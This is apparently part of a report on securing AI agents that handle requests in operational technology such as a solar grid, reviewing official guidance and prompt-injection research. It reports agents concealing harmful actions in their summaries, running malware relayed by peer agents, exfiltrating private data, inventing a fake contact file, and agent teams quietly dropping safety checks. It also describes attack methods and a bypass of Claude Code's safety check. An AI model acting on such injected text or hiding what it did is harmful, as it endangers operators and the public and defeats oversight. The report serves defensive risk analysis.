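### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

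*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA and eight other agencies, covers the system that receives messages. It lists prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI. Its main protections limit what an AI system can access and which decisions it may make.

The agencies prefer that data be pushed out of OT or passed through a broker, rather than giving an AI system lasting inbound access. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area with an audit trail. These measures are meant to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent attack path into the plant. In the solar example, the operator would send voltage readings out to the agent, which would read the aggregator's request outside OT. Only the final change to an export limit would have to travel back in.

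The agencies distinguish passive AI, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedure for changes, from active AI, which influences control directly. With active systems, a problem can grow before an operator notices it. The agencies therefore advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. Because they say "limit" and not "prohibit", the advice leaves some room for automatic action. Where an AI system updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. This report later covers the evidence on how well people perform that role.

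In the guidance, the agencies advise most firmly against using language models to make safety decisions in OT. They define safety as physical safety, in systems that can harm people or property.

The guidance does not make clear whether the solar request falls under that definition. Excess voltage can damage customers' equipment, which suggests that it does. But engineers usually treat the voltage band as a power quality matter, and separate devices protect against dangerous faults. A cautious operator would treat lifting the limits as a safety decision whenever the feeder is close to its maximum. The advice on human involvement would apply even if the operator disagreed.

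The agencies also expect owners to plan for the AI system's failure. The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the owner should set performance thresholds that trigger the switch. Logs should record the AI system under its own identity so investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary machine.

Owners should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. It may for the solar request, since conventional software can compare a requested limit with a permitted range and calculate the resulting voltage. A language model is easier to justify when the request contains something conventional software cannot process, such as an unusual condition or an explanation.

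Both of the guidance's worked examples concern predictive maintenance, a much easier case than real-time control. In the more detailed one, an AI system forecasts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the stated risk is that the owner replaces equipment too early. An engineer has weeks to question such a forecast, but may have only minutes to question how a control agent answers another company's request.

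### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

Five months later, ASD's ACSC and its partners published advice on AI agents that is stricter about which tasks to give them. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They wrote this guidance for IT environments, although its intended audience includes critical infrastructure. For governance in OT, they refer readers to the December 2025 text.

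Read literally, the restriction rules out most control agents that act on live equipment, but it leaves more room for agents that advise. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Sorting the aggregator's requests and summarising them for an engineer could count as low-risk. Lifting an export limit is harder to defend, because an operator can restore the limit but cannot undo damage or disconnections that have already happened.

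The agencies also want controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide in advance which actions need human approval. If the solar agent could decide that a request was routine, a persuasive message might lead it to skip asking for approval.

This guidance goes further on content than the industrial standards do. It recommends validating all of an agent's inputs, filtering them for prompt injection and examining their meaning to detect malicious instructions. It also recommends that developers check that the system has interpreted the intent correctly before it acts. The agencies expect these measures to "partially mitigate" many common risks.

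The aggregator's honest mistake would probably pass all of them, because it contains no malicious instruction and the control agent may understand the intent perfectly. The agencies also recommend that organisations confirm critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, which is more useful here. If the agent concluded that the feeder had spare capacity, the operator could compare that conclusion with its own measurements. This would catch the mistake only if the sources were independent of the aggregator, and the agencies do not specify how to do this on a power grid.

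The agencies also warn about trust that builds up between agents. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finance and contract systems, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow then gains the agent's privileges and uses them to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. Among other measures, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, which this report discusses later when it covers sender identity.

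The agencies say current evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and capture only part of real operating conditions. Until methods and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

### Which texts are binding

| Text | Legal force | Latest change |
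|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP | Mandatory for covered parts of the US bulk grid; most Canadian provinces also enforce NERC standards | NERC revises each standard separately |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it | Draft European amendment to the component requirements, 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-82 | Guidance | Work on a fourth revision began in January 2026 |
| Zero trust guide for OT | Guidance | First published in April 2026 |
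| Principles for AI in OT | Guidance; all actions voluntary | First published in December 2025 |
| Guidance on AI agents | General advice | First published in May 2026 |

The mandatory rules in this group were not written for language models, and they mostly exclude the distribution grid in the solar example. The two texts that deal with AI are not binding, although a regulator or court might still ask a distribution operator why it had ignored official advice.

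Some of this may change. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, digital twins and zero trust for the next edition of the agency's OT guide. The comment period closed on 23 February. The IEC (2025) has published interim guidance on internet-connected industrial devices while its committee revises parts of the 62443 series to cover such emerging technologies. Those revisions could affect how an aggregator's devices connect to the grid, but devices that report readings raise different problems from agents that argue for a request. In December 2025, CISA and its partners still listed the lack of AI standards designed for OT as an obstacle, because existing standards mostly suit IT.

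Contracts can fill part of the gap by binding the aggregator to requirements that no current regulation in this group imposes on it. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to require their OT vendors to disclose AI features, report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let owners switch those features off. An aggregator is not an equipment vendor, but the distribution operator could put similar terms into its connection agreement with the aggregator, along with a target security level for the conduit.

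## How text from outside can redirect an agent, and how often

According to the official guidance on AI agents, filters and similar measures are expected to reduce common risks only in part. Several large tests now show how much risk remains from prompt injection. The tests below targeted general-purpose models that a control agent could run on. None involved industrial equipment, which a later section covers.

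### Instructions and data in one text

A model's context is everything it receives at one step of the agent loop. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this text into instructions and agent data. Instructions come from the developer and the user and set the agent's rules and task. Agent data is what the agent collects while it works, such as emails, files and tool results. It should inform the agent's decisions without changing the task.

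For the solar request, the operator's instructions would be to assess the request and keep the voltage within its band. The data would include the feeder's voltage readings and the aggregator's message. Nothing inside the model enforces the difference between instructions and data, so the model may treat part of the message as an instruction. The agent may then abandon the operator's task, or finish it and do something else as well.

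In a direct prompt injection, the person who gives the agent its task tries to override the developer's rules. An indirect injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, arrives in material that someone else supplied. Indirect injection is the main concern for a control agent that reads other companies' messages, because it can succeed even when the agent's operator is honest. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a mid-2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant: an email could make the assistant disclose sensitive data without any action by the user.

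David C explained that a database can keep commands and data apart because it reads queries with a parser, a program that follows an exact grammar. Choi and colleagues point out that a language model interprets the structure of its data probabilistically. Markings that reliably separate data from commands for a parser only change the odds that a model will misread the text. A correct fix for SQL injection, the database version of the attack, therefore works every time, but someone has to measure how often a defence inside the model fails.

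### False data that needs no instruction

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction, which Choi and colleagues call agent data injection. They divide agent data into trusted data, which the agent's own tools generate, and untrusted data, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service supplies it, while the body is untrusted.

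Let I stand for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. The two kinds of attack then differ in where the model behaves as if A belonged:

- **Injected instruction:** Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I + A, T, U)
- **Injected data:** Model(I, T, U + A) ≈ Model(I, T + A, U)

The sign ≈ means the model produces almost the same output in both cases. In the first, the agent takes on the attacker's task, while in the second, it continues with the user's task but relies on the attacker's facts. A control agent in the second case would still assess the solar request, as the operator asked, but might treat a figure from the message as one of the operator's own measurements.

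Most defences try to keep instructions apart from data, so they have little effect on this second attack. Against the best defences that Choi and colleagues tested, injected instructions succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of attempts, while injected data succeeded in up to 50.0%. Six models without added defences accepted false data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts when it was in one common data format, and in 33.3% to 100.0% when it was in the data behind web pages. These results come from browsing, coding and similar office tasks, but they still matter for OT because a control agent needs to know which readings are its operator's own.

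A plain false statement, such as the aggregator's mistaken claim about spare capacity, is simpler still because it does not pretend to come from anyone else. Even if the agent could separate trusted and untrusted data perfectly, it would know who made the claim but not whether the claim was true.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest public source of figures on injected instructions is a three-week competition from late 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts, or roughly 3.2%, succeeded.

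Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one part of the material it would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controlled the content of a marketing email and had to use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios a second model also judged whether the agent's reply concealed what had happened, and an attack normally had to pass both checks to count as successful.

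Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%). A control agent would normally belong to the tool-calling group, since it reads and acts through tools.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for an attack in a single exchange. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone attacking a grid operator would rarely know that much.

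Two features of the scoring, however, lower the reported rate. It is calculated over all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging, and it doesn't count an attack as successful if the agent took the harmful action but revealed the attack in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%. These higher figures are more relevant to a power grid because a wrong command has the same physical effect whether or not the agent's report reveals it. Concealment also matters because an engineer who reads only the agent's summary may have no reason to look further.

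Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Many of the attacks worked in scenarios or on models other than the ones they were written for. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

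More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. A model's family and training mattered more, so an operator cannot judge a model's resistance to attack from its general ability.

### Newer models and automated attackers

Developers have since released several generations of models, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Developers now test new models against attacks from these rounds and report the results in the system cards that accompany the models.

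OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from two tests. In OpenAI's own test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes the injections. Its indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other test used 1,810 attacks from the first two competition rounds of 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

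Astra's 8.5% is not comparable with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%, which is a rate for single attempts. Both tests show a clear improvement from one model generation to the next. The second test is probably the better guide to what an outsider could do, because OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra had already faced that kind of attacker in training.

Attackers have also improved. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an automated attacker and tested it on 560 cases covering shopping, software and everyday tasks. Two earlier automated attackers had never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, two other models in Sol's series. Within ten attempts, the new attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a newer model it had never trained on.

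In OpenAI's own test of the same models, indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna and 3.32% against Terra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna was slightly more resistant than Terra in that test but much less resistant in the other.

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average rate (OpenAI, TechRepublic) | Competition attacks, within 15 attempts (OpenAI) | New automated attacker, within 10 attempts (Yin and colleagues) |
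|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 27.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | – | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | – | 93.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 8.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | 47.3% |

The columns measure different things on different tasks, so no single number shows how secure a model is. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Each result applies to a particular attacker, task and number of attempts.

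Open-weight models, which anyone can download, vary even more. They could appeal to plant owners because they can run inside a company's own network. Reflection AI planted one fixed injection in the material that 11 such models read. Depending on the model, it succeeded 0.0% to 43.4% of the time on one benchmark and 0.0% to 45.4% on another.

An attack can do harm even when it fails to achieve its goal. On the first benchmark, the weakest of those models completed 83.5% of its ordinary tasks without an attack and 51.2% under attack. In OT, where availability ranks above confidentiality, an agent that stops doing its job may be a serious problem in itself.

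### What a low rate means under repetition

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the lowest in the competition, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. This leaves a 39% chance of at least one success. That chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

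| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% (mid-range for harmful actions by the more robust models) | 18% | 87% | over 99% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition) | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

Only hostile messages count as attempts to redirect an agent. California's grid operator receives roughly 700 outage requests a day, but nearly all the senders presumably want only the outage they request, so few of those messages would count.

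Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when an average rate mixes easy cases with hard ones. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra in 18.3% of single attempts. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in about 87% of cases, but the measured figure was 45.0% because the attacker repeatedly succeeded on some cases and made no progress on others.

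Tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern over more attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that a single attempt to redirect the model succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer screen without extra safeguards. The formula gives about a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts, but in Anthropic's test the rate had reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

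The formula understates the danger when attackers learn, because an attack that has worked once can have a much higher chance of working again than the 0.5% per attempt for guessing. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attackers can also start with an attack that has already beaten another model. For several models in the competition, successes began to accumulate faster partway through, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it.

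Attack success also depends on the attacker's skill. A few participants had an outsized influence on the results, and four of the five groups of widely effective attacks that Dziemian and colleagues identified each came from a single person. An average over all participants is therefore a poor guide to what the best of them could do to a particular agent.

The practical questions for the solar operator are how many attempts a hostile sender would get and whether anyone would notice the failures. Participants in the competition saw the agent's response after every attempt and could adjust. An outside agent would learn less from each message if the control agent returned only an acceptance or a refusal, and more if it explained its reasons at length.

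### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

A filter is a separate program or model that screens text before the agent reads it, or the agent's actions before they take effect. Filters do well against attacks their designers have seen, but adaptive attackers, who study the defence and change their attacks to suit it, are much harder to stop. Chhabra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences about half the time.

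*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a more recent case, involving the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, which tested the check on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the firm measured resistance only to the attacks it tried, which did not include Rehberger's.

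Reflection AI added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions that required it to treat retrieved content as data and take its goals only from the user. The fixed injection's success rate fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on the weakest model and from 3.1% to 0.3% on Reflection's own model, Beam. The policy had little effect on ordinary work.

But Reflection AI acknowledges that the fixed injection did not adapt to the policy. In a separate test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Few individual attempts succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did.

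The other main defence is to train the model to resist attacks. Developers generate attacks, reward the model for staying on its task, and repeat with stronger attacks. Automation has made this process much more productive. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas*, its account of defending a browser agent, OpenAI argues that automated attackers let it find and fix weaknesses before criminals use them. The success rate of attacks from outside competitors fell from 27.0% against Sol to 8.5% against Astra, which supports that argument.

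However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, like the 63 near-copies in the competition. A developer who counts the attacks in a training set could therefore overestimate how varied they are.

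Training a model to resist injected instructions may not protect it against injected data. A model can learn to ignore commands in an email and still misjudge which facts in its context came from a trusted source. The usual benchmarks mostly plant instructions, so high scores on them would not show whether a model has this weakness.

### How much layered defences add

Developers usually argue that several imperfect defences together make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, and rarely claim that any one defence is enough. By this reasoning, even a modest filter would be worth having. If a model followed one hostile message in 100, and an independent filter missed one in ten of those, only one message in 1,000 would have its intended effect.

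The calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently, and they may not. An attack that misleads the agent may also mislead a filter built on a similar model. In the Claude Opus 4.6 test, safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a little over a quarter, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

The agent's task made a larger difference. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. The gap between the two settings suggests that an operator could gain more by narrowing an agent's task than by adding another filter. Such a result does not prove that an agent is safe, however, because Rehberger succeeded against a coding agent that had also been tested with no successful attacks.

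Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the attacks that worked across many models. They recommend limiting what agents can do and using designs, described in a later section, that keep untrusted text from influencing which actions an agent chooses.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, weighed the same trade-off after about 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant all failed. If those attempts were independent and of the same kind, their success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. Willison accepts that developers' training appears to make injection much harder, but points out that a more sophisticated attack could still succeed. Willison therefore still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. An agent that only drafts advice on the solar request could follow this guidance if an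 engineer checked the draft independently. An agent that lifts export limits by itself would follow it only if something outside the model could stop an unsafe change before it took effect.

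## What changes when the message comes from another agent

In most of those tests, hostile text reached the model through an email, a web page or a file. A control agent may trust a request from an aggregator's agent more than the same words in a document. The aggregator's agent may also have read hostile text elsewhere and passed it on. Even if neither agent is compromised, the two companies may use the same word to mean different things.

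### Requests from a peer agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 language models would run malware on a test computer. The researchers delivered the same harmful instruction in three ways and counted a model as vulnerable if the malware ran at least once in up to 18 attempts.

| How the instruction arrived | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| A user typed it | 17 of 18 |
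| The agent retrieved a document that contained it | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent retrieved such a document and passed the instruction on | 18 of 18 |

Llama 4 resisted the attack when it came from the user or a document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted it when it came from a document. All three ran the malware when another agent asked. One success in 18 attempts is a low threshold for counting a model as vulnerable, but the gap between documents and agents doesn't depend on it. With the most effective wording for each route, the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time through a document and 100% of the time through another agent.

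Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their experiment does not quite establish this, because it changed more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions and return the result, so it may have complied because that was its role. The first agent also passed on the command without the manipulative text around it, and that text may have helped some models recognise an attack. If the role explains part of the result, a control agent instructed to assess the aggregator's requests should be safer than one instructed to fulfil them.

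The attack's success also depended on the second agent's tools. In a follow-up with three of the models, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced general access to the computer with a tool for a single network test. The attack through another agent failed because the second agent took only the network address it needed from the message. When they gave the agent a tool with more options, all three models ran the malware again. An operator therefore has to check everything a tool can do, including functions the agent is never supposed to use.

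These models date from July 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test that included two more recent commercial models. The test involved unauthorised actions rather than malware, so it was not a replication. An agent received a claim that someone had approved an action, such as paying an expense. It could request the action, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

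In one set of 48 tasks, the proof of approval was invalid. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 requested the action in 0.8% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The open-weight models Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested it in 52.1% and 54.2%. A check outside the model was designed to reject every invalid proof, so none of these requests took effect. The difference in request rates shows that the 2025 result does not hold for every newer model, and an operator that wants an open-weight model for its own network has more reason to worry.

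In another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, some claims came with an authenticated message from an agent with authority to approve the action. When the claim was false, this approval raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of choosing the action by 33 to 42 percentage points. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the model relied more on the approval without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. A control agent could be affected in the same way if a genuine aggregator mistakenly assured it that the feeder has spare capacity.

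Even the way a system introduces one agent to another can affect how the second agent responds. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which one agent asked another for something it should refuse. Agents with the lower status in the conversation complied more often. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how the model name displayed for an agent affects whose advice a coordinating agent follows. An agent may therefore answer the same request differently depending on whether the operator describes the aggregator's agent as a senior coordinator or an outside applicant.

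### How instructions and errors spread

A hostile instruction can come from an honest company if someone has compromised its agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of self-spreading instructions to Lee and Tiwari (2024), who called it prompt infection. In a prompt infection, planted text makes each agent that reads it pass the attack on to the agents it deals with. Later researchers added that an infected agent might reword the instructions as it passes them on, so a filter that looks for known text could miss them.

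Lee and Tiwari studied groups of agents with no central coordinator. Many companies instead use an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and assigns the parts to specialised agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system in February. One specialised agent could send email, and another could query a staff database with a public table and a private one. Only users with the right privileges could reach the private table through the database agent.

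The researchers planted text in the public table. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the text and retrieved private identity numbers as well. Its reply led the orchestrator to have the email agent send those numbers to the attacker. The database and email agents had no information about each other, and the attacker never communicated directly with the orchestrator or the email agent.

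Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, using ten attacks in two versions, five questions and three sizes of database. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the correct address. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 was vulnerable to at least one attack. These models are also from 2025.

The access rule in this system worked as intended, because an outsider who queried the database could not see the private table. The planted text took effect only when someone with more authority asked a question. This is the confused deputy problem spread over several agents. For the solar operator, limiting the aggregator's permissions is not enough if the aggregator's text later reaches an agent working for an engineer with wider permissions.

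Agents do not always pass such text on. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that refused every attempt to make it broadcast an injected message to other agents. There were more than 14 variations, which included disguised text, instructions inside an image and false claims of authority. This was only one agent, but it shows that any agent in a chain can stop a message by declining to forward it.

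Intermediate agents also change messages without any attack. When Zhu and colleagues kept the final message the same, its route made no large difference in any of 27 comparisons. When intermediate agents could rewrite the message, results varied by model. In one setting, switching routes lowered GPT-5.4's rate of wrong actions by 33.3 percentage points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 6.7. An operator that tests its agent only on the aggregator's original wording may therefore learn little about how the agent will respond to another agent's summary.

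Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the best-known public example of agents addressing prompt injections to each other. *RISK ASSESSMENT REPORT Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first 72 hours. Simula counted 506 prompt injections aimed at AI readers, about 2.2% of the items. A single account was behind 61% of one common type. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, one of the researchers explains that people had instructed the most manipulative agents to behave that way.

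The 506 figure counts injection attempts, whether or not any agent obeyed them. It also depends on the sample and on how an injection is defined. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) found 13,799 injections in a later collection of 137,014 items, or about 10%. A sensible operator would not connect a control agent to Moltbook, but an aggregator's agent might read public forums or websites for market news, and the operator has no direct way to know what that agent has read.

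Ordinary errors can spread in the same way. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of a report it commissioned from Reid and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had been corrupted, and they all began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

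### One field name, two meanings

Two organisations can use the same field name for different things. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. Each agent acts correctly by its own organisation's definition, so neither reports an error.

Suppose the aggregator's agent asks the operator to release four solar units and enters 10 kilowatts in a field called "additional export". The aggregator's software uses this field for the increase at each unit, which makes 40 kilowatts in total, while the operator's software uses it for the increase across the whole group. The units connect close together, at a point where the voltage is already 1.04 per unit. In the network simulations cited earlier, each 30 kVA of local generation raised the voltage by 1% to 3%. If the units export only active power, kilowatts equal kilovolt-amperes, and the voltage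 would rise more under the aggregator's meaning than under the operator's.

| Meaning of "10 kW" | Total increase | Rise in voltage | Resulting voltage (limit 1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole group (operator) | 10 kW | 0.3% to 1% | 1.043 to 1.050 |
| For each unit (aggregator) | 40 kW | 1.3% to 4% | 1.053 to 1.080 |

The operator's agent checks the first case, finds that the voltage stays within the limit, and approves 10 kilowatts. If the aggregator's software then changes the export limits, it adds 10 kilowatts at each unit, and the voltage exceeds the limit even at the low end of the range. If the operator's software changes them, it divides the 10 kilowatts among the four units. The voltage then stays within the limit, but the customers get a quarter of the increase they asked for.

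The opposite misunderstanding would lead to a needless refusal, because the operator would calculate the effect of 40 kilowatts when the aggregator wanted only 10 in total.

Other fields in the same request could cause similar trouble. An end time of 16:00 might be local time or UTC. An export limit might apply to everything the inverter produces or only to what is left after household use. "Approved" might mean the request has passed a technical check, or that the units may start exporting.

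Network security would not catch any of this, just as it would not catch the aggregator's mistaken claim about spare capacity. A missing value would be easier to handle. Reid and colleagues describe a travel-booking agent that receives a form with no departure airport and asks for one before booking. When every field has a value, the agent has no obvious reason to ask.

Free text is even easier to misunderstand. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. A fixed message format removes some of the ambiguity, but they warn that the same field can still have different meanings. They recommend that organisations agree on definitions, test their agents together, and have both agents acknowledge the terms before either acts.

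To be useful, the acknowledgement has to put the request in different terms. If the operator's agent just repeats "additional export: 10 kW", as under NERC's rule for spoken instructions, the aggregator's agent will recognise its own figure and confirm it. A reply of "10 kW in total, or 2.5 kW for each of four units" would expose the mistake.

### Teams of agents check less

The solar request also raises the question of which agent should notice a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test data made it impossible to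 do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

Sepsis-detection software caught a smaller share of cases when a team of agents built it than when a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for two less capable models. The ranking was different on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How well a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

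In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the same differences consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their assigned parts, as developers often want, and no agent took charge of the whole task.

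Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

The same thing could happen between companies. The aggregator's agent might assume that the operator will check the voltage, while the operator's agent assumes that the aggregator has requested only what the feeder can take. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments do not show how likely this is, because all their agents ran on Claude models and worked towards a shared goal. The remedy would also be harder to apply, since the operator cannot give a safety lead permission to change the aggregator's software. The operator can still assign the voltage check to one of its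 own components and require that check whatever the aggregator's agent reports.

### Who can act: three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the rules that all the agents share. The tier determines who can prevent or correct a failure.

| Tier | Shared rules | Who can act | Example for the solar request |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The owner's own rules | The owner, over every agent | The operator's assistant sorts requests for its control agent |
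| Federated | An agreement between organisations, and shared infrastructure | Each organisation over its own agents; the members or a mediator over the shared rules | The aggregator's agent connects under a contract with the operator |
| Open environment | Voluntary standards, if any | Each organisation over its own agents; nobody over the whole | An unknown agent sends a request over the internet |

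In the first tier, the owner can inspect, change or switch off any agent. The owner can also appoint a safety lead, give every field one meaning and trace an error from start to finish. The experiments by Lupinacci, Naik and Srinivasan all used agents from a single system, so the failures they found can occur even where one organisation controls everything.

The aggregator's connection would normally fall in the second tier. The operator can still limit its own agent's permissions, filter incoming text and require a person to approve important actions. But it cannot inspect the aggregator's agent or test the two agents together unless the aggregator cooperates. The contract has to provide for agreed definitions, joint tests and incident reports. Shared identity checks and logs that both sides can verify also need common infrastructure. Without joint testing, the operator can test its agent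 against simulated aggregators, but those tests are only as good as its guesses about the real ones.

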